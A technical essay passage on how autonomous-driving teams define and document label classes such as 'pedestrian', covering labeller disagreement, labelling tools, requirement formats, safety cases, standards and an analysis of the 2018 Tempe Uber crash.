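Statistical models are another way to separate the causes of disagreement when a team has many labels but can't go back to the labellers. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides the variation in labels into four parts, including item difficulty, labeller bias and passing noise. It also tests whether one shared truth explains the labels better than truths that differ between people. The data came from a language task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another, so it is unclear how well the model would work on street scenes.

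### Agreement on a reading that does not fit

Even a kappa of 1 would not show that the labellers are using the intended concept, and the earlier error bound for two readings applies however well they agree. In a joint discussion, one confident person may persuade the others to adopt a reading that doesn't suit the car, and agreement will then rise in the next round.

The team can reduce the risk by giving the same cases to people who know how the planning software uses the class. These people say what the car should do about each object, such as give way or expect it to speed up, rather than name it. The team then compares their answers with the labels. If the labellers all write "pedestrian" for a fast powered wheelchair, but the planning engineers all want the car to expect cycling speeds, the definition needs changing, even though everyone within each group agrees.

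### Structured labelling

Ordinary labelling tools work badly for someone whose idea of a class is still changing. The labeller has to choose "cat" or "not cat" from the first picture. If the fiftieth picture shows a lion, they may not remember how they labelled an earlier one. Kulesza and colleagues developed structured labelling for this situation. Within each main category, the labeller can put doubtful items into named groups, such as "lions" or "cat posters". They can later move a whole group to the other category, merge it with another group or split it. An assisted version recommends a group for each new item and shows similar items to help the labeller decide.

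They ran five experiments, including a controlled laboratory study. Amershi reports that people preferred structured labelling to the traditional method, and that they labelled more consistently and revised their labels significantly more often when using it. The extra revisions are encouraging, because people can hardly refine a concept without changing some earlier labels.

The experiments are limited evidence for a driving project because they studied how consistently one person labels while working out their own concept. Labellers on a driving project have to apply someone else's concept, and two of them could each build tidy groups and still put "pushing a bicycle" in different categories. The groups would at least make that conflict easy to find, because the team could compare group names and categories instead of reading hundreds of separate labels.

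### Revolt

*Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) extended the idea to crowds of paid online workers. Employers often respond to inconsistent labels by screening out workers who disagree with the rest. Chang and colleagues argue that this doesn't help when the guideline is incomplete, and that it can lead employers to reject honest work. Writing a complete guideline can take too much effort, even for a concept that seems simple.

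In Revolt, nobody writes a detailed guideline beforehand. The process has three stages:

1. **Vote.** Several workers label each item. If they all agree, the item keeps that label.
2. **Explain.** If they disagree, each worker writes a reason for their choice.
3. **Categorise.** Workers read one another's reasons and sort the disputed items into groups of similar cases.

The person who commissioned the work then chooses a label for each group. For the pedestrian class, the groups might be "pushing a bicycle", "standing astride a bicycle" and "sitting in a wheelchair". Someone who knows what the car needs could decide all three in a few minutes.

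Chang and colleagues found that Revolt produced high-quality labels without a guideline, but cost more than traditional crowd labelling. Some of that cost may be recovered later, because the groups remain usable if the boundary of the class changes. A company that switched from reading A to reading B could relabel the "pushing a bicycle" group once, instead of searching the whole training set for disputed objects. Revolt also produced more accurate labels for less money than a version in which workers did not collaborate.

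Only the items that workers disagree about reach Revolt's second stage. Three workers from the 70/30 pool would agree by chance on 37% of the disputed objects, and those objects would keep the label they chose. If all the workers share an unsuitable interpretation, workers never explain or sort the items it affects. A team using Revolt should therefore still send some of the items that workers labelled unanimously to the people who know the planning software.

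Schwirten and colleagues recommend a simpler procedure for driving data. A team looks for ambiguity in its guideline, measures ambiguity in the labels, inspects examples at different levels of ambiguity and updates the instructions where labellers disagree about a case that seems obvious. It then removes the most ambiguous items from the dataset. The researchers tested this removal on EuroCity Persons, a set of street scenes from 12 European countries. After they removed every training item with an ambiguity of 0.65 or more, a pedestrian detector produced fewer false detections but missed slightly more pedestrians. Its overall performance improved, except on heavily occluded people.

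Removing an item may be sensible when nobody can tell what a blurred shape is, but it is a poor way to deal with a conceptual gap. The car will still meet people pushing bicycles, and the team will have deleted the examples it needed to decide what to call them. The experiment provides little evidence about such gaps, because the question was whether the object is a human being, and the answer should be "yes" for both a person on foot and a person on a bicycle.

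### Labelling from written instructions

A vision-language model is trained on pictures and text together and can look for objects described in words. If such a model could follow a labelling guideline, a team could try out a new definition on thousands of pictures in an afternoon. But the model has learned the ordinary use of words such as "bicycle" from the web, and a dataset may define them differently.

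In *AutoExpert*, Ma, Hua and Kong (2025) studied automatic labelling with the guidelines written for two driving datasets, *nuScenes* and PandaSet. They note that in *nuScenes* the box for a bicycle includes the rider, if there is one. They also show a picture of a crowd of bicycles, which the guideline requires labellers to mark as a group. The detector marked each bicycle separately, and every box counted as an error.

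Their method makes limited use of the guideline. Given a class's description and example pictures, a language model generates five terms for the class. The researchers try these terms on an existing detector and keep the term or combination that works best on human-labelled pictures. They then train the detector on a few example pictures per class. The scores below are mean average precision out of 100 on *nuScenes*, first for boxes in the camera picture and then for three-dimensional boxes.

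| Detector | Class names | Picture | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | Original | 16.9 | 16.1 |
| No extra training | From the guideline | 18.2 | 15.7 |
| Trained on a few examples | Original | 20.0 | 16.6 |
| Trained on a few examples | From the guideline | 20.8 | 18.2 |

Using names from the guideline raised the image score by about one point, and adding example pictures raised it by about three. Without the examples, the new names slightly lowered the 3D score. With other improvements, mostly in how the system fits boxes to laser points, the full method reached a 3D score of 25.4, compared with 12.1 for the best earlier method tested. A team still couldn't use the output as labels without extensive checking.

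The small gain from the new names is not good evidence that the detector followed the definitions. One helpful change was from "police officer" to "law enforcement officer", which means almost the same thing, so the detector was responding to the wording. A new name also can't express a rule such as "include the rider".

A detector that ignored that rule and boxed only the bicycle, following the everyday meaning of the word, would score almost as well as one that followed the rule. Suppose a bicycle is 1.1 m high and its rider's head is at 1.8 m. A box around the bicycle alone covers 61% of the correct box, and the picture score accepts any overlap of at least 50%. The score in three dimensions compares positions on the ground, which are nearly the same with and without the rider.

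In *Roboflow100-VL*, Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025) gave the instructions to models. Their benchmark combines 100 datasets from fields such as medicine, industry and sport, chosen because class names alone, such as "block" and "set" for volleyball actions, are not enough to find the objects. The researchers compared prompts containing only class names with prompts that also included written instructions and example pictures. The instructions helped one general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-VL, but made another, Gemini 2.5 Pro, considerably worse. The researchers suspect that these models had been trained to find objects using rigid prompts, so the extra text interfered.

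GPT-4o, a language model, drafted the instructions from class names and example pictures, and people then corrected them, so they were not original guidelines. Robicheaux and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o often did not use the pictures and relied heavily on the names. The same reliance on names would be a problem for a team whose definition of "pedestrian" differs from the usual one.

The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow instructions much better. A team can check this on its own pilot cases by running a model first with only the class name, then with the guideline, and then with a version that reverses one of the guideline's rules. If the guideline puts people pushing bicycles in the pedestrian class and the reversed version makes them cyclists, the model's labels for those people should change and its other labels should stay the same. If it labels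 them "pedestrian" under both versions, the label comes from what the model learned in training, and its agreement with the first guideline was a coincidence. Using written descriptions of the cases instead of images makes the result easier to interpret, because the model can't get a case wrong by missing the bicycle.

### Can disagreement between models reveal gaps?

If two models are given the same guideline and label a case differently, the guideline may be unclear. Looking for such disagreements would be an easy way to search for gaps, but neither *AutoExpert* nor *Roboflow100-VL* tests this method, because both compare model outputs with finished labels.

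The closest evidence comes from Schwirten and colleagues, who used a model to estimate how a group of labellers would have answered for each object, because the published EuroCity labels don't record disagreement. Earlier work had found such estimates highly accurate on this dataset, so a model can predict some human disagreement, at least after learning from people's answers. But high ambiguity in Schwirten's data went together with heavy occlusion, so the model mostly predicted disagreement about people who were hard to see.

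Models may disagree for reasons unrelated to the definition, as the police officer example suggests. They may also agree because they learned the same everyday meaning from similar web pages. That agreement would hide a gap in the definition, just as a shared habit among labellers does.

The pilot lets a team measure how useful the method is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two models disagree on 60 of the 400 cases, and that these include 30 of the 40 boundary cases on which people disagreed. Someone could then find three quarters of the disputed cases by reading 60 cases instead of 400, which would make the models worth running on a much larger collection of footage. The team should also examine the ten disputed cases on which the models agreed. If these are all of one kind, such as people standing astride a bicycle, running the models on more footage is unlikely to reveal others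 like them. Labellers should not see the models' answers before giving their own, since some would probably accept them and the pilot would no longer record the disagreement.

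## Documenting the definition and what it leaves open

After a pilot round, a team has rules, the reasons for them, and some cases that people still argue about. Often the team writes down only the rules for the labellers. It leaves the reasons to memory and forgets the unsettled cases until a labeller comes across one again.

### What practitioners report

Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, asked people who work on automated driving how they write and maintain requirements for labels. They held 19 interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations in Europe. They found five main challenges: missing rules for edge cases, ambiguous instructions, requirements that change during a project, inconsistency between teams and suppliers, and a shortage of money, time, staff and suitable tools. Edge cases came up in 16 of the 19 interviews.

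One of their examples is uncertainty over whether a construction worker is a pedestrian. The worker is on foot, so the doubt presumably arises because the worker stands in the lane for hours and may direct traffic, which most pedestrians don't do. Under Revision 3, a worker standing on the road is a pedestrian and one sitting on a road roller isn't, but a labeller without a written rule has to guess.

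Teams often discover such gaps only after labelling has begun. They then change the rule and send finished batches back for correction. One participant estimated that fixing errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labelling properly in the first place. This is only one person's estimate, but it supports looking for gaps early.

A data scientist told the researchers that a guideline can't be very concise and also cover every detail. Another participant complained that labellers had to read 140 pages. Someone who spends half a minute on each object can't consult a document that long, but the company needs a record of every decision. Giving labellers a short guideline and keeping the full record in a separate document makes this conflict easier to manage.

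*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) sorts the errors that participants described into 18 types. It appears to draw on the same interviews, so it doesn't independently confirm the five challenges.

| Group | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing attributes; no feedback loop; privacy omissions; omitted edge cases; selection bias; unsynchronised sensors |
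| Accuracy | Wrong class; inaccurate boxes; wrong level of detail; insufficient guidance; bias |
| Consistency | Disagreement between labellers; ambiguous instructions; labellers who don't know the purpose; poor hand-offs; limited review and logging; lack of shared standards; mismatches between sensors |

Some of these, such as insufficient guidance, are causes of bad labels rather than kinds of bad label. A single gap in a definition can also cause errors in all three groups. A participant recalled doubts about whether a person on a scooter counted as a "relevant" pedestrian. If labellers leave the person out, the data are incomplete. If they choose a class that doesn't suit the task, the label is inaccurate. If they choose different classes, the labels are inconsistent. A team that counts errors by type could record these as three problems and miss their common cause.

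The participants also described how the purpose of a label gets lost. Carmakers write requirements that pass through several suppliers, and labellers may receive an incomplete or altered version. Teams that label their own data may explain the details in meetings without writing them down. One project used a class list from the United States that didn't include trams.

The taxonomy works best as a checklist. The researchers started with 64 codes, merged overlapping ones and dropped those that participants had mentioned three times or fewer, so an error that only one expert had seen is probably missing. Four practitioners reviewed the result and found it useful. One suggested adding the severity and probability of each error, which the interviews had not measured.

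### The two documents in DARS

In *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025) propose a format for writing these requirements down. It consists of an Annotation Negotiation Card, which records what the companies involved have agreed, and a set of individual labelling rules.

In the paper's example, a carmaker, its supplier and a labelling company are preparing data for an automatic emergency-braking system in dense city centres. The companies fill in a Card for each dataset before labelling begins.

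| Field of the Card | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System and model objectives | What the vehicle and the model have to do | Missing any road user within 50 m is a safety failure; the class tells the prediction software what speed to expect |
| Operational context and representation plan | The ODD and the cases the data must contain | At least 10% wheelchair users, 15% e-scooter users and 5% children |
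| Ethical and legal constraints | Privacy and other legal rules | Faces and number plates blurred before labelling |
| Tooling, taxonomy and hand-off | Tools, file format, classes and attributes | Classes "pedestrian" and "rider", with the attribute "wheelchair"; weekly batches of 1,000 frames |
| Quality assurance and feedback | Checks, and how labellers raise questions | Weekly audit of 10% of the data; weekly calls about frames that labellers have flagged |
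| Guideline governance | Who owns the rules and how they change | The data team's lead approves every change; each batch records which versions it followed |

The second document turns these agreements into rules that all take the form "When *stimulus*, in *context*, the annotator shall *action*, with *constraint*." For example, when a pedestrian is partly hidden, in an urban environment, the annotator shall draw a box around the full estimated body, with the estimated position of the feet inside it.

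Each rule also has an identifier, a link to the part of the Card it comes from, a reason, a test and an example picture. Its type shows whether it covers a standard case, an edge case or an exception, such as an image too blurry to use. The reason for the rule about hidden pedestrians is that, to predict a person's path, the software needs to locate where they touch the ground. A labeller who knows this can make a sensible choice when the rule doesn't quite fit, for instance when a low wall hides someone's feet.

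The fixed form makes contradictions easier to find, because a team can sort the rules by stimulus and check whether any stimulus has conflicting actions. This would have immediately exposed the contradiction in the instructions for *Mixed Signals*, which told labellers both to leave unclear objects unlabelled and to mark them "unsure". But the form doesn't define the words used in the rules, so the rules depend on the class definitions in the Card. For example, "When a pedestrian is partly hidden" works only if labellers already agree on who is a pedestrian.

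### Reviewing the example

The Card in the example defines a pedestrian as "Any live person on foot (walking, running, standing)", including people who push bicycles and other small vehicles. This definition settles the two engineers' dispute in favour of reading A. The Card defines a rider as any person on such a vehicle, for example a bike, an e-scooter or a skateboard.

A person lying in the road fits neither class, because they are not walking, running or standing, and they are not on a vehicle. A labeller who follows the definitions literally will leave them out, and an auditor using the same definitions will not notice the omission.

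The quality targets can't reveal this either. The Card requires labellers to find more than 99% of road users, but if "road user" means only pedestrians and riders, they can meet that target without labelling a single person lying down. Leaving those people out conflicts with the Card's objective, because an emergency-braking system should brake for someone on the ground. Labellers have to flag ambiguous frames, but that helps only if they notice the ambiguity. The word "live" is also a problem, because a labeller often can't tell whether a motionless person is alive. The three listed postures also exclude someone sitting on the kerb. Removing the list would not be enough, because "on foot" also excludes people who are sitting or lying down.

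The example's treatment of wheelchair users is also risky. It labels them as riders, as Cityscapes does, but adds the attribute "wheelchair". Peng and colleagues acknowledge in their reason for the rule that a wheelchair user is technically a rider but moves more slowly. The attribute solves this problem only if the prediction software uses it.

Suppose the software uses only the class and predicts that riders will move at 4 m/s, the average for bicycles in *nuScenes*. A wheelchair user moving at 1.3 m/s needs 2.7 seconds to cross a 3.5 m lane, but the software predicts that they will cross it in 0.9 seconds. A car that relied on this prediction could arrive while the person was still in the lane. Overestimating the person's speed is dangerous once they are in the lane, although it is cautious while they are approaching it.

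The Card doesn't set a target for the attribute. It requires more than 95% precision in distinguishing pedestrians from riders, meaning that more than 95% of the labels for a class must be correct. A batch in which every wheelchair user lacked the attribute would still meet this target and the one for finding road users. The only test of the rule is that someone checks it during data review.

Overall targets also hide errors concentrated in one kind of case. With 1,000 pedestrian labels, 95% precision allows almost 50 mistakes, enough to mislabel every member of a small group. The weekly audit may miss them. If a rare case appears in five of a batch's 1,000 frames, a random audit of 100 frames has a 59% chance of missing all five. A better audit would check every frame that contains a known boundary case and a random sample of the rest.

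The identifiers also contain a small error. The paper's text calls the wheelchair rule Exception-3, but the published examples list it as an edge case and use Exception-3 for a different rule. In a real project, someone following the reference would find the wrong rule.

Peng and colleagues describe their example as simplified, and a full specification would contain more rules. The format also made these conflicts quick to find, because it puts the objectives, classes and targets in one document.

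### What the evaluation measured

Peng and colleagues evaluated DARS by comparing its parts with 44 root causes of the 18 error types. They judged that the Card addresses 29 of the causes (66%) and the individual rules address 18 (41%). These add up to 47, so at least three causes are in both counts. DARS addresses at least one cause of every error type, but it can't prevent some other causes, such as tired labellers.

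The researchers conclude that many labelling errors come from poor agreement about the task rather than poor execution. This is plausible and consistent with their interviews, but they did the matching themselves and acknowledge that it may reflect their own bias. They report positive informal feedback from industry partners, but had not yet deployed DARS in industry.

Matching a cause to a field on the Card shows only that the Card has a place to record the missing information. The evaluation counts incomplete guidelines as a cause that the Card addresses, because one of its fields sets out what is in scope. In the example, the team filled in that field and still had no rule for a person lying in the road. To measure the benefit, researchers could give one group of labellers an ordinary guideline and another a DARS specification, then compare how well each group's labels match what the planning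 engineers need.

### A register of conceptual gaps

DARS has a process for reviewing flagged frames, but no permanent list of the cases that the definition leaves undecided. A team can keep this list as a separate register, with an entry for each conceptual gap.

Revision 3, the pedestrian definition developed earlier, has a gap of its own. It excludes anyone who is "on a part of a vehicle meant for people", and a pedal is such a part. Cyclists sometimes set off with one foot on a pedal while they push against the ground with the other. The definition doesn't specify whether one foot is enough to put them "on" the pedal. An entry for this case, with invented project details, might read:

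| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Person with one foot on a bicycle pedal and the other on the ground |
| Competing readings | Cyclist, because one foot is on the pedal; or pedestrian until both feet are off the ground |
| Effect on the vehicle | With the person 4 m from the lane and the car 20 m from their path at 50 km/h, the car keeps its speed for a pedestrian but should already have slowed down for a cyclist |
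| Decision | Cyclist from the first frame in which a foot is on a pedal |
| Reason | The person can ride off almost immediately, so the time needed to mount no longer justifies treating them as a pedestrian |
| Owner | Lead of the data team; the planning team must agree to any change |
| Version | Rule added in guideline 1.3; batches 1 to 14 followed version 1.2, which had no rule |
| Status | Decided; labellers are still correcting batches 1 to 14 |

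Whether the gap matters depends on how it affects the vehicle. If nobody can describe the effect, the data team has to ask the people who work on the planning software before deciding.

If the team writes down which interpretation it rejected and why, it won't have to repeat the argument when new people join. It can also tell when to reconsider, for example if recordings show that people take a long time to ride off.

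Without a record of the version, the team wouldn't know which labels to correct. A participant in Saeeda and colleagues' interviews asked for proper versioning "so we know which batch followed which version of the rules". Here, the team has to check only the people near a bicycle in 14 batches. The attribute "with bicycle" narrows the search among people labelled as pedestrians, but labellers may also have called some of the disputed people cyclists.

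Labellers need only one line from this entry, "one foot on a pedal: cyclist", and the rest is for engineers and reviewers. The guideline would grow too long if every entry added a line, so rare cases with little effect on the car can stay in the register, and labellers use the default for them. An entry without a decision needs an interim instruction, such as labelling the person "pedestrian" and marking the label "undecided".

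A short register can mean that the definition is good or that nobody looked hard. The team should therefore record how it searched, including which properties it varied, which datasets it compared, and how many labellers took part in the pilot. A reviewer can then see, for example, that the team never considered people on horseback.

This information also needs to stay with the labels when they move between companies. The example Card specifies delivery in ASAM OpenLABEL, a standard format for labelled data that different companies' tools can read. But companies using the same format can still define classes differently. One supplier could label someone pushing a bicycle "pedestrian" and another could use "cyclist", and both files would be valid. The team should therefore store the guideline version and any "undecided" mark with the labels, and give the receiving company the definitions.

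### Using the register in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For an automated car, the argument has to connect the risk of a crash with the detector errors that engineers can measure. Salay and colleagues provide a template for this, called the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), which builds on their pairs of dangerous situations and perception errors.

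The main claim in ISCaP is an upper limit, γ, on the probability that a perception error causes a crash. The limit works as a risk budget:

γ ≥ γ_res + γ₁ + γ₂ + …

Each numbered term covers one dangerous situation and the perception errors that could cause a crash in it. The remaining term, γ_res, covers crashes that nobody listed. Engineers calculate each numbered term by multiplying three upper limits:

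- how often the situation occurs
- how likely the errors are in that situation
- how likely a crash is if they happen

Salay and colleagues analyse a car approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. The moving car's laser-based detector processes ten frames a second, and a tracker retains the stopped car until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. In the worst case, losing it for another five frames interrupts braking long enough to cause a crash. For a crash to happen, the detector therefore has to miss the stopped car in at least 14 frames, out of a maximum of 55 in one approach.

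In tests, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. After allowing for sampling error, the researchers used upper limits of 6.7% and 11.0%. If misses are independent, the probability of 14 or more in one approach is at most about 1 in 10,000. The researchers assumed that the situation occurs every 500 m and that 14 misses always cause a crash, which gave a limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame of driving.

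Crowded scenes account for 89% of this result, although they make up only about 4% of the data and had a lower measured miss rate. Their upper limit is high because so few frames were tested. More data would reduce this uncertainty.

A conceptual gap, however, can break the assumption that misses are independent. Suppose the definition of "car" doesn't mention parked trailers, so the labellers leave them out and the detector learns to ignore them. It will then miss a parked trailer in every frame of the approach. If one in 1,000 stopped vehicles ahead is a trailer, the probability of at least 14 misses in an approach is at least 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit for the whole situation. The tests would not show this, because missing an unlabelled trailer doesn't count as an error.

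Salay and colleagues note that the independence assumption also fails for unusual cars and that these cars need a separate formula. The register can supply a list of such cases. A team can give each gap that affects safety its own term in the budget, based on how often the car meets the case in a dangerous situation. If the team can't estimate how likely a crash is, it can cautiously assume that every such encounter ends in one. Once the team has settled the definition and corrected the labels, it can test the detector on the case in the usual way.

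Gaps that nobody has found belong in γ_res, which is difficult to estimate. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a list of US crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles, and using the remaining 0.6% as a basis for γ_res. They acknowledge that this assumes data on human drivers also apply to automated cars. The assumption is particularly doubtful for conceptual gaps, because a human driver doesn't need a class called "trailer" to know that something is in the way.

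The definition also supports the argument by fixing the meaning of its terms. In a talk based on *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Simon Burton described "assurance claim points", the places where a safety case relies on something that itself needs justification. One of his examples is whether there is a consensus on what counts as a pedestrian. If the team only assumes a consensus, nobody can be confident that the safety requirements are adequate. The team can support the claim of consensus with the written definition, the pilot's agreement figures for each kind of boundary case, and the register.

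Burton calls the uncertainty at this point severe and suggests two ways to reduce it. One is the broader requirement to detect every obstacle, which Salay and Czarnecki also suggested. The other is to restrict the ODD. A car that drives only on motorways will rarely meet anyone pushing a bicycle, but that restriction doesn't help a company whose cars are meant for cities.

### The specification paradox

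Burton (2022) lists the use of training data in place of a detailed specification among the challenges machine learning poses for safety assurance. In a later talk, he described a "specification paradox": if engineers use machine learning because they can't specify the behaviour they want, how can they specify the conditions under which the result is safe? More test data from the same source won't answer this, because it will have the same omissions as the training data.

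A safety requirement, like a labelling rule, doesn't have to describe how to find a pedestrian in pixels. Burton's example requires the system to detect each pedestrian within the critical range in any sequence of N images, accurately enough to avoid a collision. Engineers still have to set N, the critical range and a limit on position error, which they can derive from the car's speed and braking distance.

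It also needs a definition of "pedestrian", which cannot be calculated. A written definition and a register make the paradox less severe, because the team can state the requirement for the cases it has decided and list the others. The paradox remains for cases nobody has thought of.

### What the standards require

The main standard for this kind of problem is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448. It covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken, including those caused by "insufficiencies of specification" for the whole vehicle or its electronic components. A pedestrian class that leaves out people lying in the road would be an example, because the detector could work as specified and still fail to report them.

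The standard's section on modifications that reduce risk covers restricting the system's functions and updating the input to "Specification and design", so a team that discovers a gap should revise the specification as well as the model. According to Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, clause 11 requires companies to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and clause 13 requires them to monitor vehicles in use. A gap recorded in the register is no longer unknown, so the company should assess it separately and not count it as part of the risk from unknown scenarios.

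The first edition, published in 2022, is still the current one. ISO marked it for revision in October 2025, and a working group has drafted a second edition that will replace it. ISO lists the new edition in French as *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch report that their earlier list of safety concerns helped inspire it. Their newer list has 14 concerns, including limits on how fully an ODD can be specified, poor labels, and mismatches between what a company intends, what it specifies and what it builds. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case, so a team can also use the definition and register as evidence in that case.

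The person with one foot on the pedal shows how intention, specification and implementation can differ. The planning engineers want the car to expect a cyclist, the old guideline has no rule for this case, and the trained model classifies the person as a pedestrian. Testing the model against the old labels won't reveal the mismatch.

A gap can also appear in a definition after the team has finished it. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which the makers of many detection datasets did not foresee. A model trained on those datasets would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian. Someone therefore needs to be responsible for the register for as long as the cars are on the road.

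## Handling undecided cases in operation and revising the definition

Cars will meet undecided cases, and each time the software will have only a second or two to respond. The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is unusually well documented because the car's software recorded every class it gave to a woman pushing a bicycle, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the sequence after investigating the crash.

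### The Tempe crash

The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system. One employee sat at the wheel to supervise it. Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March, the car was travelling at about 45 mph in the right-hand lane of a lit road when the woman walked across from the left, at a point with no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
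|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from here on, from the laser scanner) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
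| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually got the goal of travelling along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions and treated the object as new.

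Most times the software reclassified the woman, it predicted that she would stay where she was. When the class stayed the same for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Neither prediction put her in the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was already partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer round her to the right. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that was no longer possible. The car hit her at about 39 mph.

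The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it could not have assigned her the goal of crossing, because Uber had made no provision for people who cross outside a crosswalk. It might still have predicted a crossing from her speed if it had classified her as a pedestrian continuously. The NTSB attributes both the misclassification and the failure to predict her path to the missing provision. This explains the failure to predict her path better than it explains the misclassification, since the investigators also found that the system could identify pedestrians in general.

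### Separating the failures

Two of the software's assumptions were conceptual failures. It linked "bicycle" with travelling along a lane, which is true of most people riding one but not of someone walking one across the road. It also linked crossing the road with crosswalks. Uber could have foreseen the second problem, because its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators had occasionally met people crossing elsewhere, and it trained operators to expect them.

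The record of classes can't show whether Uber's labellers had a rule for people pushing bicycles. A model trained on labels that followed reading B would output "bicycle", but a model could also output it by mistake. "Vehicle" and "other" fit neither reading, so a better definition of "pedestrian" would probably not have prevented those errors.

Discarding the earlier positions was a tracking failure, because the software could have used them to detect that an object was moving steadily towards the car's lane, even without classifying it.

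The braking design failed later. When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the crash would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. The software suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and the operator could take over. It then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften a collision. Uber also limited how quickly the software could increase braking. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph under that limit, and to about 23 mph under the higher limit that Uber adopted afterwards.

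Volvo's emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and slowed the car to under 10 mph before impact in the other three.

Supervision also failed. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. Uber recorded its operators on camera but rarely reviewed the footage, and it had stopped putting a second operator in each car.

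The choice between readings A and B probably mattered in Tempe, but only because the software relied heavily on the class. If it had kept her earlier positions and given them more weight, it could have predicted the crossing under either reading.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes and to allow for people crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's braking on. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. Uber reported that the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian at 88 m and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is the company's own result. The software also contained other changes, so the replay doesn't show which change made the difference.

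### Acting without a settled class

If a car's software can't choose between "pedestrian" and "cyclist", it can fall back to a broader class, such as "person near the road", and the planning software can allow for anything a pedestrian or cyclist might do. Uber's "other" class was a dangerous fallback because it could include people on foot, yet the software treated everything in it as stationary, so doubt about the class made the car less cautious.

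A safe fallback for this pair has to cover cycling speeds, as a merged class would, but the car uses it less often. If the car passes 200 people a day and 3% of them are undecided cases, it uses the fallback for six people instead of all 200.

The car can also keep both readings and plan for the worst case. Which reading is worse depends on where the person is. Suppose someone with a bicycle is 4 m from a 3.5 m lane and moving straight towards it. Walking at the average speed used earlier, 1.3 m/s, they will be in the lane from 3.1 to 5.8 seconds from now. Riding at 4 m/s, they will be in it from 1.0 to 1.9 seconds from now. If the planning software allows for both speeds and everything in between, it has to keep the car out of their path from 1.0 to 5.8 seconds, almost twice as long as for a pedestrian alone. Choosing "cyclist" as the cautious class would let the car through after 1.9 seconds,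 when someone on foot would not yet have reached the lane.

A system can react to an object's position and motion without classifying it. In Tempe, the woman had just entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 74 m away. The lane was 4.1 m wide, and she was partly in the car's lane 2.4 seconds later, so she was walking at roughly 1.7 m/s. Under the braking assumptions used earlier, the car needed 44 m to stop, and about 48 m remained even when the software first output "bicycle". Software that extended her recorded movement in a straight line could have stopped the car without identifying her.

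This approach depends on reliable tracking, and it can't anticipate movement that hasn't started, such as a waiting cyclist setting off. It also causes needless slowing, because many people walk up to the kerb and stop, and until they stop, they move the same way as someone about to cross.

Finally, a company can narrow the ODD. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it used a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and drove at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, a car needs about 16 m to stop instead of 44 m, so it can wait longer for the situation to become clear, but the service is smaller and slower. Narrowing the ODD suits cases tied to particular places. A company that hasn't decided how to treat people on horseback could keep a city taxi service off country lanes and lose little, but it would have to give up most of the city to avoid people pushing bicycles.

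### Planning for several possibilities with PURSS

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues work out the worst-case approach in *PURSS* (2020), short for "perceptual uncertainty aware responsibility-sensitive safety". It extends responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS turns common-sense duties, such as not hitting the car in front and not cutting in recklessly, into formulas. Its aim is that no collisions would happen if everyone followed the rules. For following another car, the minimum gap is

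own distance during reaction time + own braking distance − front car's braking distance

The formula needs the front car's speed, and RSS assumes that perception supplies it correctly. *PURSS* drops that assumption. It replaces the single description of the scene with a set S of possible descriptions, large enough to contain the true one with a chosen probability α. An action is allowed only if it is safe for every description s in the set:

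Safe(S) = ⋂ Safe(s), over all s in S

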